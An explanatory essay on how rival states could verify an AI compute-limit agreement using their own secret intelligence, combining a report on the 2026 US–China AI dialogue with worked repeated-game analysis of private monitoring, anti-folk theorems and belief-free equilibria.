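# Private Monitoring by National Intelligence and Cooperation on AI

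## How states watch each other's AI programs, and what private monitoring means

Private monitoring is a term from game theory for a long-running relationship in which each party has its own imperfect evidence of what the others are doing and does not know what evidence the others have. Two states that agree to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and rely on their own intelligence services to check on each other would be in roughly this position. Suppose that the United States and China have agreed to cap the computing power each uses to train new AI models, and the White House receives a classified report that China has exceeded the cap at an undeclared site. China knows whether the report is true, but does not know that it exists, what the analysts based it on, or how sure they were.

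Washington may respond by secretly exceeding the cap itself, and Chinese intelligence may notice. If the report was wrong and China had kept to the cap, this will look to Beijing like an unprovoked breach, and Beijing may respond in kind. An agreement can collapse this way even though both governments wanted to keep it. If both had seen the same report at the same time, they could at least have argued about whether it was correct.

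### A game of restraint and racing

Game theorists usually study such agreements with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, both states choose whether to restrain (keep to the agreed AI limit) or race (secretly exceed it), without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
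| **United States restrains** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **United States races** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by 0.5 if it races, whatever China does. It gets 1.5 instead of 1 if China restrains itself, and 0 instead of −0.5 if China races. China faces the same payoffs. If they play only once, both race and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had restrained themselves. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Their order makes the game a dilemma, and their sizes determine how patient the two states must be to sustain mutual restraint if the game is repeated.

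States can escape this outcome when the game repeats with no known end, because each can then make its future conduct depend on what the other did before. How much this helps depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the weight a player gives to the next period relative to the present one. A payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes next period, δ² if it comes the period after that, and so on. If mutual restraint gives each state a payoff of 1 per period, restraint by both sides forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) to each. This is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 2 when δ is 0.5.

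Suppose for the moment that each state sees exactly what the other did, and that both follow a strategy known as grim trigger: they restrain until the first sign of racing, then race for ever. A state that breaks the agreement gets 1.5 once and 0 from then on. Restraint is at least as good as long as 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1.5, which requires a discount factor of at least one third. The threat is also believable, because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race for ever. Such a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state gains by changing its strategy if the other doesn't. *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2008) describes an equilibrium of a repeated game as a self-enforcing agreement. States need this kind of agreement because no court can compel them to comply.

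The one-third threshold is harder to meet than it looks because the discount factor also includes the chance that the game continues. A government might value next year at 0.95 of this year but see only a 30 percent chance that the contest will still be open by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.3, or 0.285, which is below one third, so it will race even if the other side is certain to find out. Some leaders do talk about AI as a contest that will end with a winner. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". If a government believes this literally, better monitoring would not save an agreement. Secret evidence is a separate problem, which can arise even between very patient states.

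### Perfect, public and private monitoring

The calculation above assumed perfect monitoring, in which every player sees exactly what the others did. In practice, a state gets only a signal, which is imperfect evidence of the other side's action. The signal may look clean when the rival raced, or it may be a false alarm that looks suspicious when the rival showed restraint.

Under public monitoring, all players see the same, possibly noisy, signal and know that they all see it. A joint inspectorate that sent one report to both capitals would come close to this. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own signal and does not know what the others saw. Almost-public monitoring is an intermediate case in which the signals are private but nearly always agree.

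The table shows how often each combination of signals occurs when both states show restraint and each government receives a false alarm in one period out of ten. Its purpose is to separate the privacy of evidence from its quality. In the last row, the two governments' errors are independent.

| | Both clean | Only Washington alarmed | Only Beijing alarmed | Both alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
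| **Almost-public** | 89% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| **Private, independent** | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |

Each government's error rate is the same in every row. The rows differ in how much Washington can infer about Beijing's evidence when its own report is suspicious. Under public monitoring, Washington knows that Beijing has the same report. In the almost-public case, it can be 90 percent sure that Beijing's report is suspicious too. With independent private signals, the probability is 10 percent, the same as if Washington had seen no report.

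A public signal is also common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Almost-public signals are not common knowledge, because each state is unsure what the other has seen. Washington thinks Beijing has probably seen the alarm, but it must also allow that Beijing saw it and doubts that Washington did, and similar doubts arise at each further level of beliefs about the other's beliefs.

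Kandori formalizes this. The players' actions in a period, a, determine the probability p(ω|a) of each possible combination of signals ω, with one signal for each player. At any point, a player knows only its private history, which is the record of its own past actions and signals. Public monitoring is the special case in which all players receive the same signal with probability one. Two assumptions keep the evidence from becoming conclusive. First, every signal can occur whatever the players have done, so no signal proves what they did. Second, a player's payoff in a given period depends only on its own action and signal, so it cannot work out the rival's action from its payoff. The payoffs of 1.5 and −0.5 in the running example are therefore averages. The second assumption seems reasonable for a hidden training run in its early months, but less so once the resulting model is in use.

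Private monitoring makes it hard for each player to predict what the others will do. Kandori explains that with perfect or public monitoring, players always share an understanding of what they will do next, because their plans depend on events they have all seen. For those settings, theorists have proved folk theorems, which state that patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome. With private monitoring, a player's plans depend on signals that nobody else has seen, so the others have to estimate those plans statistically. The estimates become complicated within a few periods, even when the strategies are simple. In 2008, Kandori wrote that there was still no complete description of the equilibria of such games.

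Kandori's leading example is a group of firms that have agreed to keep prices high but may secretly offer their customers discounts. Each firm sees only its own sales, and poor sales may mean either that a rival has cheated or that demand has fallen. The firms could find out which by comparing their figures, but antitrust law forbids it. Governments face no such law, but they have their own reasons for not sharing what they observe.

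### Where a state's signals come from

Satellites photograph sites, and some carry infrared or radar sensors that work in the dark. A large AI data centre is conspicuous because of its heavy power supply and extensive cooling equipment, so satellite images can show that one exists and is growing. They show little about what the computers inside are doing. Arms-control treaties protect part of this collection as national technical means (NTM), which are a state's own satellites, sensors and similar systems, used to check a treaty without entering the other state's territory.

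Intercepted telephone calls, messages and data traffic can reveal things a photograph cannot, such as an order or a complaint about a deadline. They tend to arrive in fragments, much of the traffic is encrypted, and the people speaking may be misinformed or boasting. A human agent, such as a laboratory engineer or a ministry official, can explain what a project is for and hand over documents. But an agent sees only part of a program, may exaggerate to please whoever is paying, and may be working for the other side.

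Cyber access, or covert entry into the other state's computer networks, could in principle provide the most direct evidence, including the logs of a training run. It is also the method hardest to distinguish from an attack or theft, though all spying on AI laboratories has this problem.

American and Chinese services would also be watching different things, since each collects evidence about the other's country. If an American analyst mistakes an ordinary data centre in China for a forbidden one, that does not make a Chinese analyst more likely to make a similar mistake about a site in Texas. The last of the three rows in the table is probably the closest to the case of two states that rely on national intelligence alone.

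Governments keep this evidence secret mainly to protect the agents, devices and techniques that produce intelligence, which intelligence officers call sources and methods. Disclosure can destroy them. In August 2019 President Trump posted on Twitter a sharp photograph of a damaged rocket launch site in Iran. Amateur satellite watchers soon used the shadows and the viewing angle to work out which American reconnaissance satellite had taken it, and anyone could then judge how good the satellite's camera was. This disclosure did fairly little damage, since the satellite kept flying. Disclosure can do more harm to other sources. People who learn that their telephone is tapped change how they talk, an agent whose report becomes public may go to prison or die, and a network administrator who learns of an intruder can shut the intruder out within hours.

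Governments also keep their findings private because some of the material comes from allies who have not agreed to its release. Another reason is that disclosure reveals what a government has missed. If a state has two hidden sites and is accused over only one, it can infer that the other has probably not been found.

A state can make the accusation and withhold the evidence. This is easy to do but proves little, because a government looking for a pretext could make the same accusation. The details that would convince a sceptic, such as the date of a conversation or the serial numbers of the chips, are often the ones that would lead investigators to the source. Keeping intelligence private is therefore partly a state's choice, whereas most of the models treat privacy as a fixed feature of the players' environment. A state can disclose what it knows if it accepts the risk to its sources.

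### The US–China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. At the meeting, American officials proposed a dialogue that would also be used to report AI incidents bearing on national security, and Bessent spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency", according to Lonergan. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called an exchange in that month's trade consultations the two sides' first dialogue on AI.

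The state visit produced two agreements on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two countries to communicate about SI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is the same in substance and gives November as the date of the next round. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

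Lonergan points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel has an enforcement or verification mechanism, and that neither would restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, and not as arms control. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not settle who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a well-run channel would carry only what a government chose to disclose. It might help with an accident that both sides want to contain, but a state that was secretly racing would have no reason to disclose that.

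Before the November meeting, Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for the technology, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

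The most definite result concerns weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He sometimes described the pledge as covering "any military decisions" and sometimes as covering major military operations, which are very different commitments. The pledge extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work. It would also be hard to monitor, since a strike approved by a person and one ordered by a machine can look identical from outside.

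It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange promised for November. AsiaOne and BigGo Finance reported what the leaders discussed at the summit, but neither mentioned a session of the dialogue or any document from one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

No agreement limiting AI development is in force between the United States and China, so there is no record of compliance or violations, or of how often either country's intelligence has wrongly suspected the other of cheating. There is only theoretical and experimental evidence, and evidence from other fields, mainly nuclear arms control, on how such an agreement would hold up if each country monitored the other with its own intelligence. Counting missiles was in some ways easier than finding a training run, so the arms control record may overstate what intelligence could detect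 in AI development.

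## Theory: why a threat that works on shared evidence fails on secret evidence

Grim trigger held the agreement together when each state saw exactly what the other did. Real evidence contains errors, and how much harm they do depends on who sees the evidence. The example in this section keeps the payoffs of the American–Chinese game and sets the discount factor at 0.9. In every period there is one report on each state's conduct, which either raises an alarm for racing or is clean. Each report is wrong 5 percent of the time, whether the state raced or restrained, and the two reports err independently. The cases below differ only in who sees the reports.

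### Both governments read both reports

Suppose that a joint inspectorate sends both reports to both capitals. Under grim trigger the two states restrain as long as both reports are clean, and race for ever after an alarm in either. If both restrain, both reports are clean with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Call the total value of this arrangement to one state V. The state gets 1 now and, if both reports are clean, faces the same prospect next period:

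V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9025 × V, so V = 1 / 0.18775 ≈ 5.33.

Multiplying the total by 1 − δ = 0.1 gives an average of 0.533 per period, compared with 1 if there were no errors. The difference comes from false alarms, which end the agreement after about ten periods on average.

A state that races once and then returns to the strategy gets 1.5 now. The agreement survives only if the report on that state misses the racing and the report on the other state is clean, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The total is

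1.5 + 0.9 × 0.0475 × 5.33 ≈ 1.73,

or 0.173 per period. Racing in every period is worth slightly less, at 0.157. Restraint is therefore worth about three times as much as racing, and the threat deters.

Both states are also willing to carry out the threat. If both follow the strategy, nobody has cheated when the first alarm arrives, and both governments know that the alarm is false. They race anyway, because each knows that the other has read the same report and is about to race. The alarm works as an agreed cue to start racing, so its accuracy hardly matters. The response can also be less drastic. In the cartel models that Kosenok (2005) reviews in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, when firms all see a low market price, they overproduce for several periods and then cooperate again.

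### Each government reads only the report on its rival

With secret evidence, Washington sees only the report on Beijing, and Beijing sees only the report on Washington. Each state still follows grim trigger, but only an alarm from its own intelligence service can set it off.

Suppose Washington receives an alarm after the first period. It trusts that Beijing is following the strategy, which starts with restraint, so it concludes that the alarm is false. Because Washington also showed restraint, it is 95 percent sure that Beijing received a clean report and will show restraint again. Washington must now decide whether to retaliate.

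Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, offer a convenient way to answer this. Washington's rival either is still restraining itself or has started racing permanently, and Washington can compare its two options in each case. The table gives Washington's total payoffs.

| | Beijing still restraining | Beijing already racing |
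|---|---|---|
| **Washington ignores the alarm** | 5.56 | −0.52 |
| **Washington races for ever** | 1.57 | 0 |

"Ignores" means that Washington restrains now and goes back to watching for the next alarm. The entries come from the same kind of equation as before:

- If both race, each gets 0.
- If Washington races against a restraining Beijing, it gets 1.5 now and the same prospect again only if Beijing's report misses the racing: 1.5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 1.57.
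- If Washington restrains against a racing Beijing, it loses 0.5 now, and again for as long as its own report misses the racing: −0.5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ −0.52.
- If both are restraining, each gets 1 now. Next period both are still restraining with probability 0.9025. With probability 0.0475 only Washington has had an alarm and switched, with the same probability only Beijing has, and otherwise both have. The total is (1 + 0.9 × 0.0475 × (1.57 − 0.52)) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9025) ≈ 5.56.

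Washington weights the columns by 95 and 5 percent:

- Ignoring the alarm: 0.95 × 5.56 + 0.05 × (−0.52) ≈ 5.26, or 0.526 per period.
- Retaliating: 0.95 × 1.57 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 1.49, or 0.149 per period.

Washington ignores the alarm, and Beijing would do the same in its place. But if neither state acts on first-period alarms, either can race in the first period and gain 0.5 without being punished, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. The agreement fails because both governments can work out in advance that neither will retaliate. In the collapse described at the start, by contrast, Washington retaliated over a false report and Beijing took it for an unprovoked breach.

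An alarm in a later period is a little more worrying. Suppose Washington's first report was clean and its second is an alarm. Before the alarm, Washington saw a 5 percent chance that Beijing had received a false alarm of its own in the first period and switched to racing. The new alarm raises that chance to 50 percent. Beijing may also have only just been alarmed, so Washington puts the probability that Beijing will still restrain next period at 47.5 percent. After a longer clean record, that probability is about 46 percent. The totals in the table imply that retaliation is worthwhile only when the probability is below about 12 percent, so Washington would ignore these alarms too.

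Patience makes the problem worse, because a patient state has more to lose by wrecking an agreement that is probably intact, and so it wants much stronger evidence that the agreement is over before it retaliates. A less patient Washington, with a discount factor of 0.5, would retaliate as soon as it put the chance of continued restraint below 61 percent.

Better sensors do not help either. If false alarms occurred in only 1 percent of cases, Washington would be 99 percent sure after a first-period alarm that Beijing had seen nothing, and would have even less reason to act. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) write in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* that grim trigger has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise. The claim is about monitoring that is nearly perfect but still fallible, since the ordinary threat works when there are no errors.

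The same failure can occur without grim trigger's endless punishment. *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) finds it in a relationship that lasts only two rounds. Two traders send each other fruit, one lychees and the other mangoes. Good fruit costs more to supply, and it occasionally spoils on the way. A trader can punish a poor first shipment by refusing to trade in the second round. If both traders can see the condition of everything that arrives, this threat can make it worthwhile to send good fruit in the first round, and the loss from mistaken punishments shrinks towards zero as spoilage becomes rare. If each sees only what it receives, a trader who receives bad mangoes blames the journey, assumes that the partner is happy with the lychees, and trades again. No equilibrium without randomization then supports good fruit in the first round, unless the traders'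 signals are highly correlated.

### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

In both versions of the example, Washington gets the same alarm and knows it is false. With shared reports, it is common knowledge that punishment is due. With secret reports, only Washington knows that its rule calls for punishment, and it would be starting the punishment alone.

Telling Beijing may not be enough to close the gap. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that exchanging messages can still leave two sides far short of common knowledge. The game is related to an old puzzle about two generals who will win only if they attack together, but whose messengers may not get through.

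Two players each choose A or B. Normally A is the better choice. Occasionally circumstances change, and both would gain from choosing B together, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than each would have gained by choosing it together. Only the first player sees the change. When it happens, the first player's computer automatically sends a message to the second player's, which automatically confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each player can see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

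Suppose that 5 percent of messages are lost. A second player who has received nothing concludes that circumstances are probably normal and chooses A. The first player knows that circumstances have changed but has received no confirmation, so either the message or the confirmation was lost. The message is the more likely one, at 51 percent, because it had to be sent first. In that case the second player has heard nothing and will choose A. Choosing B is too dangerous at those odds, so the first player also chooses A. A second player who sent one confirmation and heard nothing back can reason the same way about the first player, and the argument repeats at every later stage. Even after fifty confirmations the players still choose A, although both know that they would both gain from B.

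Many readers find Rubinstein's conclusion hard to believe of real people, and it does depend partly on the automatic replies. In a version by Binmore and Samuelson (2001), *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, players choose whether to send messages, and sending one reduces the sender's payoff. This version has several equilibria, including one in which the players ignore messages and another in which a single message is sent and both act on it if it arrives. However, *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, found that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

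A monitored AI agreement does not need the infinite chain of knowledge. In the worked example, Washington would join a punishment if it were at least 88 percent sure that Beijing had already switched to racing. A shared report makes Washington certain of this, while a secret alarm in the first period makes it only 5 percent sure.

### Matsushima's anti-folk theorem

So far the failure concerns particular threats. Hitoshi Matsushima's *On the theory of repeated games with private information. I* (1991) extended it to a whole class of strategies. The result is known as an anti-folk theorem, because its conclusion is the opposite of the folk theorems'. It rests on the following assumptions:

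- The signals are independent. Once a player knows what everybody did, its own signal does not help it guess what the others saw.
- The players do not communicate.
- They use pure strategies, which prescribe a definite action after every private history and never randomize.
- They ignore payoff-irrelevant history. If two private histories leave a player with the same beliefs about what the others have done and seen, the player acts in the same way after both.

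Under these conditions, the only equilibria repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every period. In the running example, both states race in every period and get 0, no matter how patient they are or how good their intelligence is, as long as it can be wrong.

The argument generalizes Washington's reasoning. In an equilibrium with pure strategies, Washington knows what Beijing does in the first period before any report arrives, so it learns nothing about Beijing's action from a report on that period. Because the signals are independent, it also learns nothing about Beijing's evidence. Its beliefs are the same after a clean report as after an alarm, so by the last assumption its behaviour is the same. The same holds for Beijing. First-period conduct therefore does not affect later play, and each state chooses the action with the highest first-period payoff, which is to race. Second-period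 actions are then as predictable as first-period ones, so the same reasoning applies to the second period and every later one.

Economists saw this theorem as a serious obstacle. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, blamed it for years of slow progress, because it implied that any positive result would need randomization and nobody had much idea which kind would work. But Matsushima himself later showed that cooperation is still possible under private monitoring. Matsushima (2001), in *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma that keeps the earlier theorem's independent signals, pure strategies and ban on communication, and requires almost nothing of the signals' accuracy. The assumption about payoff-irrelevant history is therefore the main source of the earlier negative result. The published version,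 Matsushima (2004), *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, again obtains the folk theorem with independent signals and players whose discount factor is close to 1.

### What the assumptions mean for intelligence services

Independence is plausible as long as the two services watch different countries by separate means. It would be less plausible if both relied on the same commercial satellite company or the same leaky chip distributor. A spy inside the other side's intelligence service would also undermine it, since Beijing would then know some of what Washington had read. When errors tend to coincide, a service that sees an alarm has reason to think its rival has seen one too, which weakens the case against retaliation. Bhaskar and Obara found that two players can both start on grim trigger with certainty and keep to it only if their errors are sufficiently positively correlated.

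The model's ban on communication represents a government that keeps its alarms secret to protect sources and methods. The ban covers even a vague hint that something looks wrong, so it is stricter than real diplomacy, in which governments can complain privately. Kandori notes that communication restores the folk theorem.

Ignoring payoff-irrelevant history is a sensible way to read intelligence. If a report does not change a president's view of what Beijing is likely to do next, it gives the president no reason to change policy. To escape the theorem with pure strategies, a government would have to act differently on two reports that leave it with identical expectations. Both actions can be optimal only if they are equally good for the government. Belief-free equilibria, in which each player's strategy stays optimal whatever the other has privately seen, rely on this kind of indifference.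 It is less clear that a cabinet would start racing on a report that gave it no reason to prefer racing.

The assumption of pure strategies is the least realistic of the four. It means that each government is certain, before it reads any intelligence, that the other is complying. Few governments trust a rival that much, and distrust restores some of the threat's force. Suppose Washington had initially seen a 30 percent chance that Beijing was racing and would continue. One alarm would raise this to 89 percent, just enough for Washington to retaliate. Sekiguchi relied on this effect in the first positive result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under private monitoring. In that result, each player begins by racing with a small probability, so an alarm is evidence that the other player is racing.

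Suspicion is only a partial remedy. *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) considers every equilibrium in which players never return to cooperation once they have stopped, including those that start with randomization. If the players are patient enough, all of these equilibria give them close to the worst payoff that a rival can force on them, which is 0 in the running example. Very patient states would therefore do badly under an AI agreement that relied on permanent retaliation, even if neither fully trusted the other, and would need some way to return to restraint.

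All of these negative results also depend on the evidence being inconclusive. In Kosenok's model, two firms agree to limit their output, and each sees only its own price. Random shocks move the two prices independently, but only within a fixed range, so a price lower than the shocks alone could cause proves that the other firm has overproduced. The firm that discovers this raises its own output in the next period. The cheat sees the effect in its own price, and both then overproduce for good. If the shocks are small enough, the firms can sustain full cooperation at the same discount factors as under perfect monitoring, 9/17 (about 0.53) and above. For an intelligence service, the equivalent would be evidence that no innocent activity could produce, such as authentic logs of a forbidden training run, but not a jump in a data centre's power use, which could have an innocent cause.

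Most intelligence is closer to the power reading, with many gradations between clean and alarming. *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games* (Pęski 2012) studies evidence of roughly this sort, with infinitely many possible signals and no sharp gap between the beliefs that neighbouring signals produce. The players in its model sort past events into a finite number of categories, and small private shocks change their preferences from period to period, as domestic politics might for a government. The shocks mean that a player's behaviour can shift only gradually as its beliefs shift, but with finitely many categories it can change only in steps. Both can hold only if behaviour does not respond to the evidence at all, so the players again repeat the one-shot equilibrium.

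Pęski's theorem does not cover the independent signals of the worked example, and it fails if any one of its main assumptions is dropped. He offers it partly as a criticism of the positive results, because their strategies often depend on minute details of past events and he finds it hard to imagine anyone using them. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for governments, because a leader usually acts on a short summary and a confidence level while analysts keep the details.

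## Theory: cooperation when neither side shows its evidence

A government that is sure the other has complied will ignore a secret alarm. Theorists have found two ways to solve this problem without communication. Kandori (2006), in *Chicken in Prison*, calls them the belief-based and belief-free approaches. In the belief-based approach, each government keeps estimating what the other has seen, and the strategies leave it unsure enough of the other's compliance that an alarm can change its mind. In the belief-free approach, each government is equally well off however it responds, so it doesn't need to estimate what the other has seen.

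### Leaving room for doubt

Sekiguchi began the belief-based approach in 1997 by giving each state an initial chance of racing, which makes an alarm informative. Each state first chooses privately and at random between two plans, grim trigger and racing in every period. It is willing to choose at random only if both plans are equally good for it, and this condition determines the odds.

The condition allows little cooperation in the running example, where the discount factor is 0.9 and reports are wrong 5 percent of the time. Let q be the probability that Beijing starts with grim trigger. From the earlier totals, grim trigger is worth 5.56q − 0.52(1 − q) to Washington and permanent racing is worth 1.57q. The two are equal when q is about 12 percent, so each state races from the start 88 percent of the time and gets only about 0.02 per period. Even this arrangement fails, because Washington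 would not retaliate if an alarm followed two clean reports. After the clean reports, it would put the chance of Beijing's continued restraint at 93 percent. The alarm would lower that to 38 percent, but retaliation is worthwhile only below 12 percent.

Again, patient states have too much to lose by retaliating. Bhaskar and Obara solve this by making the players artificially impatient. As Heller (2017) describes the construction in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, the players divide the periods into strands and treat each as a separate game. With nine strands, periods 1, 10, 19 and so on form one game, and periods 2, 11, 20 and so on form another. Each strand has its own opening lottery, and a report from one strand has no effect on the others. Because the next move in a strand is nine periods away, its effective discount factor is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

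At that discount factor, the two plans are equally good when the rival starts with grim trigger 93 percent of the time. Retaliation is now the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will continue its restraint is below 93 percent. A run of clean reports keeps that chance at about 95 percent, but one alarm cuts it to 46 percent or less, so Washington retaliates after any alarm. The agreement is worth 0.87 per period. Bhaskar and Obara proved that strategies of this kind come close to full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if the monitoring is accurate enough.

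Sustaining cooperation this way requires a very odd policy. If a period is a year, Washington must disregard a 2027 alarm in all its dealings with Beijing until 2036.

### A belief-free agreement

Michele Piccione found the first belief-free equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) gave a much simpler one, and *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) then defined the whole class. In such an equilibrium, Washington would have no reason to change its strategy even if it learned everything in Beijing's files.

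An agreement of this type for the running example needs only two modes. A state restrains in restraining mode and races in racing mode. After an alarm, a state in restraining mode switches to racing mode with probability p, and after a clean report, a state in racing mode switches back with the same probability. Otherwise, each state stays in its current mode. Both states begin in restraining mode.

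The probability p must leave Washington exactly indifferent between restraining and racing. If p were lower, Washington would always race. If it were higher, Washington would always restrain, even after an alarm, so its threat to race would not be credible.

Let R be Washington's total payoff from now on when Beijing is in restraining mode, and N its total when Beijing is in racing mode. If Beijing is restraining, Washington's options are worth:

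- Restrain: 1 + 0.9 × [R − 0.05p(R − N)]
- Race: 1.5 + 0.9 × [R − 0.95p(R − N)]

Racing gains 0.5 now and raises the chance of an alarm in Beijing from 5 to 95 percent. The two options are both worth R when 0.9 × 0.9 × p(R − N) = 0.5, so p(R − N) ≈ 0.617. The first line then becomes R = 1 + 0.9R − 0.028, which gives R ≈ 9.72.

If Beijing is racing, the options are worth:

- Restrain: −0.5 + 0.9 × [N + 0.95p(R − N)]
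- Race: 0 + 0.9 × [N + 0.05p(R − N)]

These are equal under the same condition, so one probability works for both switches. The second line gives N = 0.9N + 0.028, so N ≈ 0.28. Then R − N is 9.44, and p = 0.617 / 9.44 ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percent.

The table sets out Washington's totals in the same form as the earlier one for grim trigger.

| | Beijing restraining | Beijing racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains now** | 9.72 | 0.28 |
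| **Washington races now** | 9.72 | 0.28 |

Washington would much rather Beijing restrain itself, but whichever Beijing chooses, Washington does equally well by restraining or racing. So it may be willing to race with a probability of 6.5 percent after a first-period alarm, even if it knows for certain that the alarm is false. The total of 9.72, multiplied by 0.1, is 0.97 per period, out of a possible 1.

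Errors in the reports cause the loss of 0.03. For these payoffs the value is 1 − 0.5e/(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate, so it would be 0.995 at an error rate of 1 percent and 0.625 at 30 percent. The discount factor affects only p, which is 0.6 percent at a discount factor of 0.99 and 59 percent at 0.5. Below a discount factor of about 0.37, even certain retaliation is too weak.

### Slow and fast retaliation

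If Washington raced in every period, Beijing would take about 16 periods on average to switch to racing, because the response comes only 6.5 percent of the time. Washington would get 0.97 per period, the same as it gets by complying, while Beijing would get −0.32. When both comply, the first lapse comes after about 150 periods on average, but the states are then as slow to leave mutual racing as they were to enter it, so over a very long run each would race half the time. Complying still yields as much as 0.97 because the agreement starts with restraint and the discount factor gives little weight to the distant future.

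A quicker design has the same value. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski 2007) uses strategies that depend only on the latest report. A player cooperates after a clean report and defects with a fixed probability after an alarm. With the running payoffs, that probability is 41 percent, and the punishment lasts one period unless another alarm arrives. If both states start with restraint, each again gets 0.97, but under this design each restrains in about 97 percent of periods however long the agreement lasts. This design looks more like a policy a government might adopt, since the government would respond to suspicion fairly often and return to restraint quickly.

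### Why grim trigger does worse

Secrecy does not help, even though grim trigger was worth only 0.533 per period when both governments read both reports. Its value was low because grim trigger permanently ends the agreement after any alarm, true or false.

A milder rule does far better with the same shared evidence. Whenever either report raises an alarm, the two states hold a joint public lottery with about a 7 percent chance of triggering a permanent race. This is just enough to deter racing, and it raises the value of the agreement to 0.94. States that share their reports can also use the belief-free agreement, because by definition it still holds when each side learns what the other has seen. Shared evidence therefore allows everything the belief-free agreement achieves, as well as other arrangements.

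### How general the results are

Ely and Välimäki proved a full folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma. It holds even when signals are independent, if monitoring is accurate enough. The theorem also covers unequal agreements. Olszewski constructs an example that lets one player defect without consequences in nearly half of all periods, while the other must be deterred from defecting in every period.

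The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to belief-free strategies. Ely and colleagues show that in most other games these strategies cannot produce a folk theorem, even as monitoring errors vanish. This matters if an AI agreement has a different structure, for instance because states choose among several levels of effort rather than only between restraining and racing. In 2006 Johannes Hörner and Olszewski extended the folk theorem to general games with almost perfect private monitoring. Their players divide time into long blocks and need no beliefs about each other's past play at the start of a block, though they may need them within it.

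Longer reviews also help when the evidence is poor. In Matsushima's folk theorem for independent signals, a player keeps to one action through a long phase, and the other player judges it on the whole record. A thousand reports that are each right only 55 percent of the time together provide good evidence, although any one of them provides almost none. As reviews get longer, the loss from errors, which patience could not reduce in the 6.5 percent example, shrinks towards zero. Under an AI agreement, however, a state could race throughout a long review before anyone responded.

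The broadest result is in Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022). It covers almost all two-player games, needs neither communication nor a public lottery, and requires only that each player can receive a large enough variety of signals. Intelligence can support many degrees of suspicion, so it probably meets that condition better than the two-signal example does. Pęski's negative theorem also assumes a rich variety of signals, but its players sort past events only into coarse categories. So how finely governments can adjust their policy to the evidence matters at least as much as how much evidence they have.

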